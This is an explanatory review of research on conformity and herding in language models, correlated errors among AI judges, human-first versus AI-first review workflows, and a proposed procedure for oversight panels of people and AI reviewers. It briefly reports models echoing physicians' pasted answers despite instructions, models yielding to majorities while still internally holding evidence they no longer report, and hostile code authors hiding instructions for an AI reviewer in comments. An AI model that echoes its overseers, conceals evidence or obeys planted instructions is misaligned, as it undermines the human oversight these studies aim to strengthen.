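In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models a trading task that Cipriani and Guarino had given to 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders can each buy or sell one unit of an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and everyone sees the earlier trades. In every round, all eight say what they would do with a good signal and what they would do with a bad one, and a computer then picks one to trade. Because traders give both answers, the experimenter can see directly when they would ignore their signals.

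A trader's best choice depends on how the price is set. In one version, a computerised market maker sets it at the asset's expected value given the trades so far. The price then already reflects everything the earlier trades reveal, so a trader should always follow her own signal. In another version, the market maker is programmed to treat most trades as random, so it moves the price much less. After several purchases the asset may still be underpriced, and buying can be the best choice even for a trader with a bad signal.

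| Choice | Professionals, full price adjustment | Models, full price adjustment | Professionals, slow price adjustment | Models, slow price adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| No trade whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

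Hansen and Lee call the choices in the first row rational and conclude that models herd less than people. Their conclusion describes the average, but individual models differed widely. When the price adjusted fully, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so in only 37% and 38%, less often than the professionals.

When models did ignore their signals, they always traded against the crowd. In one case, a model with a bad signal bought the asset at 15.52 because it valued it at 30, since a bad signal on its own leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100. But the price reflected earlier trades, which had already lowered that chance to about 16%. The bad signal lowered it further, to 7%, so the model should have sold. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify the models' explanations for their choices, and in about 63% of them the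 model had valued the asset using only its own signal.

The same habit is clearer when the price is fixed at 50. As with Banerjee's diners, a trader should then herd once one side is far enough ahead. Herding was the best choice in 38% of the models' decisions, yet they never herded and followed their own signals 99.7% of the time. Each model gave up some profit, but anyone watching the trades could have recovered nearly every signal, as with sealed reports.

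Instructions changed this behaviour. Whenever herding was the best choice, Hansen and Lee added a line to the prompt telling the model to buy, or to sell, regardless of its signal. With the fixed price, herding was optimal in 51% of decisions. Models herded in most of these (44% of all decisions) and in another 4% where it wasn't optimal. With the slow price, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. Nova Pro never herded with the slow price, even when told to. Because the added line gave away the answer, we can't tell from this result whether models can work out for themselves when to herd. An organiser who wants a good joint verdict should not give this instruction, because it makes members hide their signals.

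Telling the models to act as a professional trader, or as a human swayed by greed and fear, had little effect. Relabelling the signals had a much larger effect. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal under full price adjustment fell from 61% to 20%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its signal every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, was largely unaffected. All four models are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave.

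### When the prompt gives everyone's accuracy

The traders had to infer how informative earlier trades were. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), nine models judged medical, legal and investment cases with two possible answers. Each model received one piece of private evidence and the answers of one to three colleagues. The prompt gave the accuracy of every piece of evidence and every colleague, so the models did not have to infer it.

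The researchers estimated the weight that models gave each source, where 1 is the correct Bayesian weight. In the legal task, where everything was right only 55% of the time, models gave their own evidence a weight of 0.81 and each colleague's answer 1.55. In the other two tasks, all the weights were below 1. Multiplying each weight by the source's true strength gives the accuracy that models in effect assumed:

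| Task | Stated accuracy of every source | Own evidence treated as | Each colleague treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 67% | 65% |

The researchers conclude that great uncertainty pushes models from weighing evidence towards something like social conformity. The table suggests a milder reading, because a weight of 1.55 only means treating a colleague who is right 55% of the time as if she were right 58% of the time. The three tasks differed in subject as well as accuracy, so the legal setting itself may have made models more deferential.

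The tendency did affect close calls. When one colleague contradicted a model's own evidence and the two were equally strong, models followed their own evidence in 61% of investment cases, 54% of medical cases and 40% of legal cases. Either choice is equally good for the model, but following its own evidence reveals that evidence to those who speak later. Models gave human and AI colleagues the same weight.

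The experiment made these colleagues independent, so it doesn't test whether models can recognise a run of copied answers, as they would have to in a real cascade.

Models sometimes give no weight to a colleague's report when the prompt doesn't say how reliable she is. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models guess which of two urns a chip came from, using a chip of their own and another participant's report of a second chip. The reporter told the truth 80% of the time, but the models had to estimate this. If a chip indicates the right urn 70% of the time, the report does so 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so it deserves some weight. In one comparison, models gave it none in 13% of sessions when the prompt didn't describe the reporter, 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and 77% when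 it described a Black one.

Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate made them discard reports roughly twice as often. Showing them over twelve rounds whether each report had been true worked better, and nearly closed the racial gap in trust in four of five model configurations. Describing a panel's members to an AI reviewer may therefore lead it to disregard some of their evidence, while showing it their track record helps it use that evidence.

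### Facing a wrong majority

Many conformity experiments follow the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models abandoned their own judgment for the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. In a comparable study of people, the figure was 32%.

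Arbitrary group labels changed how often the model adopted the answer of the seven other participants. It did so in 16.4% of cases when the prompt assigned everyone to "Group Blue", but in only 4.2% when the model was in Group Blue and the others were in "Group Green". Adding one participant with the right answer, which greatly reduces conformity in people, didn't help when that participant belonged to the same group as the majority.

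A low rate of conformity is not always good, though. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time on two-option questions is contradicted by seven independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. Their combined strength is 2.84 against its 2.20, so it should adopt their answer. In this experiment the majority was always wrong, so a model that ignored the others would have got a perfect score. Testing whether models follow too much also requires majorities that are right. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) distinguishes between following better and worse answers in group discussions. It finds that following a better answer helps, but a single switch to a worse one can erase the group's gain.

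A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to other models' answers, so *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares models that see others' answers with models that only reconsider their own. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines models' internal activity and finds that models that yield to the majority still represent their original premise, so they may retain evidence they have stopped reporting.

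### Questions without a right answer

Models follow one another much more when the question is a matter of taste. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Agents running on the same model took turns. Each saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups of 720 agents, each agent could also see how many recommendations every song had received.

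Seeing these counts shifted the agents' recommendations away from those of agents who chose independently. Averaged over 13 models, the shift was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. For every model, when the most popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. Human groups also moved away from independent preferences, but in 15 of 16 groups the later choices moved back towards them. The models' choices did not consistently move back.

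More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough because people listened to the songs and chose how many to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. An agent choosing from titles also has little information besides the counts. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs, the effect shrank.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured the pull of a majority against a model's own preference. They gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent learned what all the others thought and chose a side. If m is the lead of the first opinion, from −1 (nobody holds it) to 1 (everyone does), the probability that the agent chooses it is close to

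P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own preference. An agent is undecided when the majority's margin exactly offsets its preference (m = −h), as when h = 0.2 and the group is split 60–40 the other way. If β is at most 1, a group always drifts back to the opinion its members prefer. If β is 2, a large majority for the other opinion can persist whenever h is below about 0.27. Such majorities could persist for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with ChatGPT.

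Larger groups make the outcome more predictable, but not necessarily closer to what the members would choose alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same one of two words. As groups grew, they became more likely to settle on one particular word, and above a certain size they always chose it if they reached agreement. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In one case, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Agents in this game had a strong reason to conform because they earned points for matching.

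These results may differ because models rely on whichever evidence the prompt makes most explicit. The traders were given the accuracy of their own signal, 70%, but had to work out what earlier trades implied, and they relied on the signal. The market price also gave them something to compare with a value calculated from that signal. When the prompt included everyone's accuracy, models used all the evidence and made modest errors. In the song and opinion experiments, agents saw a count of others' choices but had no private evidence of known accuracy, and the count strongly influenced them. This explanation is a conjecture, since no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

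### Why agreement between models counts for less

Agreement can mislead even when panel members never see one another's answers. Copies of one model share training data and tend to misread a case in the same way. Different models that read the same documents will miss whatever the documents leave out. In both cases, the strength of each answer as evidence can't simply be added to that of the others.

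Suppose five AI reviewers are each right 70% of the time. In 40% of cases they all rely on the same clue, so they are all right or all wrong. In the other 60% they judge independently. Their majority is right 78.2% of the time (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 83.7%), compared with 83.7% for five independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers can never raise the majority's accuracy above 88%, because in 40% of cases the panel is no more accurate than one reviewer.

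The loss is greatest when the panel is unanimous:

| Vote | Majority correct, five independent reviewers | Majority correct, shared clue in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 98.6% | 75.8% |
| 4 to 1 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

A unanimous verdict from these reviewers is only slightly better evidence than one reviewer's opinion. A four-to-one vote is much stronger evidence, because the dissent shows that the reviewers did not all rely on the same clue. Real models share errors in less regular ways, so a split vote may not be stronger than a unanimous one in practice, but unanimity among similar models still deserves suspicion.

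A common formula converts n members into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. In the example ρ is 0.4, so five reviewers count as 1.9 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so they counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority was right in 72.0% of cases and the best single judge in 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be cases where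 the people were wrong.

Using newer models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses in 400 cases:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
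| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The leading models made few errors, but they tended to make the same ones. Adding weaker models brought in more independent evidence, but the resulting majority was less accurate than that of the best three models alone. The equivalent number of judges is therefore useful for deciding how far to discount agreement, but not for choosing the most accurate panel.

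Reading the same documents, like sharing training, can make agents act alike. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song varied how many documents trading agents had in common. The agents never communicated, but the correlation between their trades rose from 0.04 when they shared no documents to 0.41 when they shared all of them. Their average profits did not consistently improve. The correlation doesn't directly measure shared errors, because agents may also make the same trade when it is correct.

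Shared errors also affect models that judge other models' work. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company.

If members speak in turn, one widely used AI system can determine everyone's answer. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, extends the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues to a line of speakers in which some rely on the same AI signal and the rest have independent signals. Nobody knows who is using the AI. If the AI is much more accurate than the independent members, everyone ends up with the answer its signal favours. When that signal matches the first answer, the AI's users follow the consensus. When it differs, the first AI user to speak contradicts the consensus,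 and the others switch because they can infer that only the AI's signal could have justified this. If the independent members are right 70% of the time, this happens whenever the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time. The group's long-run error rate then equals the AI's own, however many independent members there are. Raising the AI's accuracy just past that threshold can make the group wrong more often, because the independent members stop contributing.

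### Choosing whether to speak, pass or wait

No published experiment seems to have tested strategic delay in language models directly. Such a test would give models private signals of known accuracy, penalize waiting and let them choose when to answer, as Sgroi did with people. So we don't know whether models with strong evidence would answer first, or whether models would learn anything from another model's silence.

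The trading experiment is the closest test of passing, because traders could decline to trade. The professionals declined regardless of their signal in 12–17% of decisions, and the models almost never did. Models usually abstained only when they calculated that a trade would bring no profit. That would make a model's decision to pass easier to interpret than a person's, but the models could not trade later, so abstaining could not be a way of waiting for information.

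Work on conversation deals with timing for other reasons. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), a paper on agents that play the party game Werewolf, notes that models often know what to say but not when to say it. In one system it describes, agents bid for the right to speak next. In another, one component decides whether to speak and a second writes the message. In a third, an agent continuously generates private thoughts and rates how motivated it is to express each one. A bid or a rating could serve the same purpose as timing in Schmieter's jury if it reflected the strength of the agent's evidence. Werewolf doesn't test this well, because some players win by deceiving the rest.

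An organiser could instead ask models how confident they are and call on the most confident first. This works fairly well when the evidence comes with numbers. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, average confidence within each task rose with the true probability of the favoured answer. In the investment task, it was 63%, 78% and 87% when the true probabilities were 70%, 84% and 93%.

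Confidence was less reliable for comparing answers between tasks. Models were 68% confident in legal answers that had a 65% chance of being right, and 63% confident in investment answers that had a 70% chance. Ordering speakers by confidence would have put the weaker evidence first. Some models were also consistently more confident than others given the same evidence.

Most reviews don't come with stated probabilities, so a model must judge its own reliability. The models in *More Debate, Same Evidence* were right less often when they claimed 90% confidence than when they claimed 60–70%, so ordering them by confidence would have put them in nearly the wrong order. An organiser should therefore check each model's stated confidence against its accuracy on similar past cases before using confidence to decide who speaks first.

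## Should a human overseer answer before seeing the AI's view?

A human overseer and an AI system form a panel of two, and the speaking order matters here too. In an *AI-first* workflow, the overseer sees the AI's answer along with the case and then decides. In a *human-first* workflow, she records a provisional answer, then sees the AI's and may revise her own. With *separate answers*, each answers without seeing the other's response, and a third party or a fixed rule combines the two. In the first two workflows the overseer makes the final decision, so the result depends on how she treats advice she disagrees with.

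### Radiologists who answered first

An early study, *Who Goes First? Influences of Human-AI Workflow on Decision Making in Clinical Imaging* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), compared the first two workflows. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each showed. An AI tool gave a probability for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional diagnoses.

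The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI slightly less often than the AI-first group, on 89% of findings against 91% (p = 0.04). The gap was wider for findings the AI had flagged, of which they identified 65%, compared with 71% in the AI-first group. Most of this wider gap came from non-urgent findings. For flagged findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 65% and 67%.

The human-first group resisted good advice as well as bad. The clearest evidence comes from findings on which experts seldom disagree:

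| Radiologist's diagnosis correct | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Showing the AI's view first raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong, but the study was too small to measure such differences reliably. If they are real, showing the AI's view first improves overall accuracy when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the human first. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present, and a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%.

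Radiologists in the human-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion after a disagreement. When they had identified a finding that the AI had not flagged, they asked for one 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the AI-first group. For critical findings, the rates were 9% and 22%. These figures are imprecise because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but they suggest that recording a disagreement does not by itself prompt further checking.

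Answering first took no measurable extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. It may have made the AI seem less useful, since the human-first group found it useful on 17% of images and the AI-first group on 36%, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

### Clinicians and a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which 70 physicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour and could discuss them with an AI. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as medical databases, then consulted the AI and either revised or kept their answers.

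| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before consulting the AI | 75% |
| Human first, after consulting the AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI helped in either order. The three-point difference between the orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference. The AI-first group did 8.9% better (interval 1.1 to 16) on the part of the score that covers the final diagnosis and next steps, but this was one of several comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

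Unlike the radiologists, these physicians benefited from the chance to revise. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. This may be because they received a written critique of their reasoning, whereas the radiologists received only a probability and a flag. The physicians also had to decide explicitly whether to keep each answer. No study has varied these features while holding the order fixed.

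Participants who answered before seeing the AI's view took slightly longer per case than those who answered after (688 seconds against 631), but this difference could also be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who were supposed to answer first but had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

The order affected the AI's answers too. Physicians in the human-first group pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. The model was instructed to disregard those answers when forming its own view, but it didn't do so reliably. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of human-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. Some of the agreement that reassured these physicians therefore came from the AI repeating their own answers. An organiser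 can avoid this by giving the AI only the case at first, and showing it the overseer's answer after it has produced its own.

Order also matters outside medicine. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in one order or the other. On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when they read it first and 0.4 when they read it second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants nevertheless rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries.

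These ratings have no right answer, so the experiment can't show which order leads to better judgments. Every participant had already rated the product from the seller's description, yet the AI summary still strongly influenced those who then saw it. This suggests that recording an opinion first is not enough to protect it from the AI's influence. An overseer's first answer is useful only if she has examined the evidence before giving it.

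### Holding on to a first answer

People who have already committed to an answer often reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten existing datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. When people's judgment conflicted with the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected about two-thirds of the corrections they needed.

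In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the AI correctly identified every confirmed case of this serious heart-valve disease, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of the cases. The cardiologists' reporting changed little after they received the AI's advice, especially among the most experienced, but they agreed with one another more and worked faster.

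Confidence partly explains why people keep their first answer after seeing the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 people, in which a person's first answer to a reasoning problem differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. This relationship remained after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people held on to their mistakes as well as to answers backed by better evidence.

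People change their answers more readily when they can adjust them by degrees. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw one piece of advice and then made a final forecast. They gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert, with the rest on their first forecast. On a second measure, which counts cases less when the advice was far from the first forecast, the weights for the personal AI and the expert were closer to 0.4. Participants still gave the AI's advice substantial weight, but a yes-or-no verdict would hide this kind of partial change.

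Showing people more detail about an AI's advice may make them defer to it more without improving their judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied this detail for an AI that was right 75% of the time. It reports that the versions differed in how often people followed the AI, but hardly at all in how well people told correct advice from incorrect. Overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

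### Combining the AI's evidence with one's own

People can also misuse advice without rejecting it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied 227 radiologists who estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

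Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The prediction improved accuracy when the AI was confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were confident that a disease was absent less accurate. Clinical history did improve the radiologists' accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

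Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose the chance of disease was 50% before the X-ray, and a radiologist and an AI each raise it to 80% because of the same shadow. The combined probability is still 80%, but if the radiologist counts the shadow twice, she gets 94%.

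Their study didn't compare showing the AI's view before the overseer answers with showing it afterward, but the second error matters for both workflows. An overseer who answers first and then finds that the AI agrees may become overconfident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of this mistake, in which the overlap between human and AI knowledge helps determine whether advice improves or worsens decisions.

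Lay people make a different error, according to Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with the help of GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. The researchers describe people's use of evidence with the formula

log-odds of final estimate = a × (log-odds from own evidence) + b × (log-odds from the AI)

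Both weights should be 1 when the two pieces of evidence are independent and the starting odds are even. The fact-checkers' weights were 1.6 for their own evidence and 0.8 for the AI's. The radiologists' were 0.87 and 0.26. Suppose a person's own evidence alone makes a statement 70% likely to be true, and the AI's alone makes it 20% likely. Together they make it 37% likely, so she should answer "false". With the fact-checkers' weights she arrives at 56%, and with the radiologists' at 59%, so she answers "true" either way. The fact-checkers' error comes mainly from overrating their own evidence, and the radiologists' from underrating the AI's.

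The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave even odds. This did little damage to accuracy, partly because the AI was usually right when it was certain. Asking people to answer first would presumably keep them working on these statements, but the experiment did not test that.

It did test how much people gain from seeing the AI's view at all. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time.

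| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's view | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's view | 72.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its view | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its view | 74.9% |

When the AI handled the statements it was sure about, hiding its view on the rest from the overseer made results only 0.2 percentage points worse, a difference compatible with chance. An uncertain AI's view gives an overseer little information, so she can answer these cases independently with almost no loss.

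### Leaving the disagreement to someone else

If overseers are poor at weighing the AI's answer against their own, an organiser can give that job to someone else. Berger and colleagues propose a rule called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they differ, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

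Berger and colleagues simulated this rule, which nobody used in the original experiments, by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI help. The rule beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 on average. The least accurate people gained the most, at 8 points, and the most accurate gained 1.9. The rule needed a second person in 22–49% of cases. It did worse than advice in three comparisons where the AI explained its answers, all of them about spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right about these reviews only 51% of the time, so the second person's answer was little better than chance.

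The gain comes from better decisions when a person and the AI disagree. In the paper's averages, they disagreed in about 34% of all cases, with the AI right in 21% and wrong in 13%. When people made the final decision themselves, they adopted the AI's answer too rarely and settled these disagreements correctly in about 17.5% of all cases. The second person did so in 21% of all cases, siding with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and opposing it 47% of the time when it was wrong.

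But taking the AI's side in every disagreement would also have been right in 21% of cases. On these averages, the second person improved on the first person's handling of advice, but didn't raise accuracy above the AI's own, because people and the AI tend to find the same cases hard. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person was right less than half the time, although people working alone were right in about 69% of all cases. In some individual datasets, the rule did beat the AI.

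### When the AI is more accurate than the overseer

The gap in accuracy between an AI and its overseer can be large. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Such a gap changes the choice of workflow, as a simpler example with two possible answers shows.

Suppose an overseer is right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the AI's. When she answers first, she then switches to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it is right and she is wrong, and 20% of the time if it is wrong and she is right, the rates Berger and colleagues found. Suppose also that seeing the AI's view first raises both rates by 20 percentage points, in line with the finding that changing the interface mostly affects how often people defer. If the overseer and the AI answer separately, a second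 person who is also right 80% of the time decides when they disagree.

| AI alone | Human first | AI first | Separate answers, second person breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 86.4% |
| 80% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| 99% | 86.6% | 90.4% | 95.7% |

If seeing the AI's view first makes the overseer defer more to right and wrong advice by the same amount, showing it first helps exactly when the AI is more accurate than the overseer. But once the AI is right more than about 83% of the time, an overseer who answers first and keeps the last word does worse than the AI alone. Separate answers work best until the AI's accuracy reaches 94.1%. Two people who agree should overrule the AI only below that point, where they are more likely to be right than it is. Shared errors would lower this threshold, and the results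 in the last column also require a second person in up to 38% of cases.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate a similar shift for fact-checking. With web access, the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 86.4% of statements, and they calculate that people shown its view would be right on 83.0%. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the statements but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. The researchers did not test this with people. Their estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

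Besides its effect on accuracy in each case, the overseer's own answer helps show where the AI may have gone wrong. If the AI in the example is right 90% of the time, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. An overseer who answers first disagrees with it on 80 of those errors, but if she sees its view first, she ends up disagreeing on only 48. Her agreement is also stronger evidence that the AI is right when she answers independently. The AI is right in 97.3% of the cases where her first answer matches its own, compared with 94.0% of the cases where she agrees after seeing its view.

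This benefit lasts only if someone keeps her first answer, even when she later revises it, and follows up the disagreements. It also becomes more expensive as the AI improves:

| Per 1,000 cases, overseer right 80% of the time | AI right 90% | AI right 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the AI is wrong | 80 | 8 |
| Disagreements in which the overseer is wrong | 180 | 198 |
| False alarms for each AI error caught | 2.25 | 24.75 |

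Whether catching one error justifies 25 false alarms depends on the harm the error would do. It may when the decision is whether to release a dangerous system, but it probably doesn't for a routine document check.

Average accuracy can also hide the cases where an overseer is most useful. In *AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis*, the AI alone outperformed clinicians who had its help in 19 of 24 comparisons on the overall severity of a retinal disease. But 18 of the 24 clinicians did better than the AI at recognising the disease's late stage. An organiser who wants to find such strengths needs overseers to answer before seeing the AI's answers, because later answers mix the overseer's judgement with the AI's.

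## How should an oversight panel be run?

An overseer who answers before seeing the AI's view leaves a record of her own judgment, and every member of a larger panel can do the same. Suppose an AI agent has proposed a change to a company's code, and a panel of people and AI models must judge whether the change is safe to merge. The evidence so far supports this procedure:

1. Every reviewer gets the same material and works alone, with each AI reviewer in a fresh session.
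2. Each reviewer submits a sealed report with a verdict, a probability that the change is unsafe, and reasons.
3. When the last report is in, the organiser reveals them all together, without names.
4. The reviewers discuss the points on which they differ, for one or two rounds.
5. Each reviewer records a final vote privately, and the organiser keeps it alongside the sealed report.
6. A decision maker outside the panel weighs the votes by each reviewer's track record.

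No experiment has tested this whole sequence on a mixed panel. The most similar procedure is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts answer alone, see one another's answers, discuss them and answer again. An analyst then combines the second answers. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, researchers have used the protocol in conservation, intelligence analysis and biosecurity, and it has helped people predict which research findings will replicate. Those panels consisted of people, so extending the results to AI reviewers is an inference.

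### Sealed reports

Having panel members submit their first answers before seeing anyone else's has the best support of any step. In theory, the decision maker then learns every member's signal when both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. The FDA's switch to simultaneous voting suggests that this helps human panels too.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among language models with the vote that precedes it. Three copies of a small model answered each question alone and then debated for three rounds. In a control condition, they reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Debate raised accuracy over the first vote by 1.2 percentage points for two of the three models tested, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more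 often after debating than after reconsidering alone. A team of identical small models has little to gain from discussion, so mixed panels may benefit more.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) contains a usable report form. Three AI reviewers work in parallel. Each must work out what a correct solution would do before reading the proposed one, then give a decision, a confidence score from 1 to 5, a justification that cites specific lines, and a list of errors. A probability would be more informative than the five-point score. The prompts in *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) add a sensible guard against free-riding: "Do not assume another agent will review your answer."

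AI reviewers should also be independent of the agent that wrote the code. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a review in a new session was a better starting point than a second review in the session that produced the work, but did not establish that a new-session review beats a single self-review. A new session doesn't help with faults that a whole model family tends to miss, so at least one reviewer should come from a different family. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns of such faults, and of hostile authors who hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a comment or variable name. The prompt should therefore clearly separate the submitted code from the reviewer's instructions.

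### Revealing and discussing them

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends workshops in which an analyst shows everyone's estimates without names, to reduce the influence of seniority and reputation. The UAI trial provides only weak evidence for hiding names.

AI reviewers may benefit from knowing a colleague's track record. Batra and colleagues told three models that an argument's author was either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The record influenced all three models more than the title did, and they trusted a professor with a poor record less than an author with no description. An organiser can therefore show reviewers each colleague's measured accuracy instead of their name and title, provided the figures are real.

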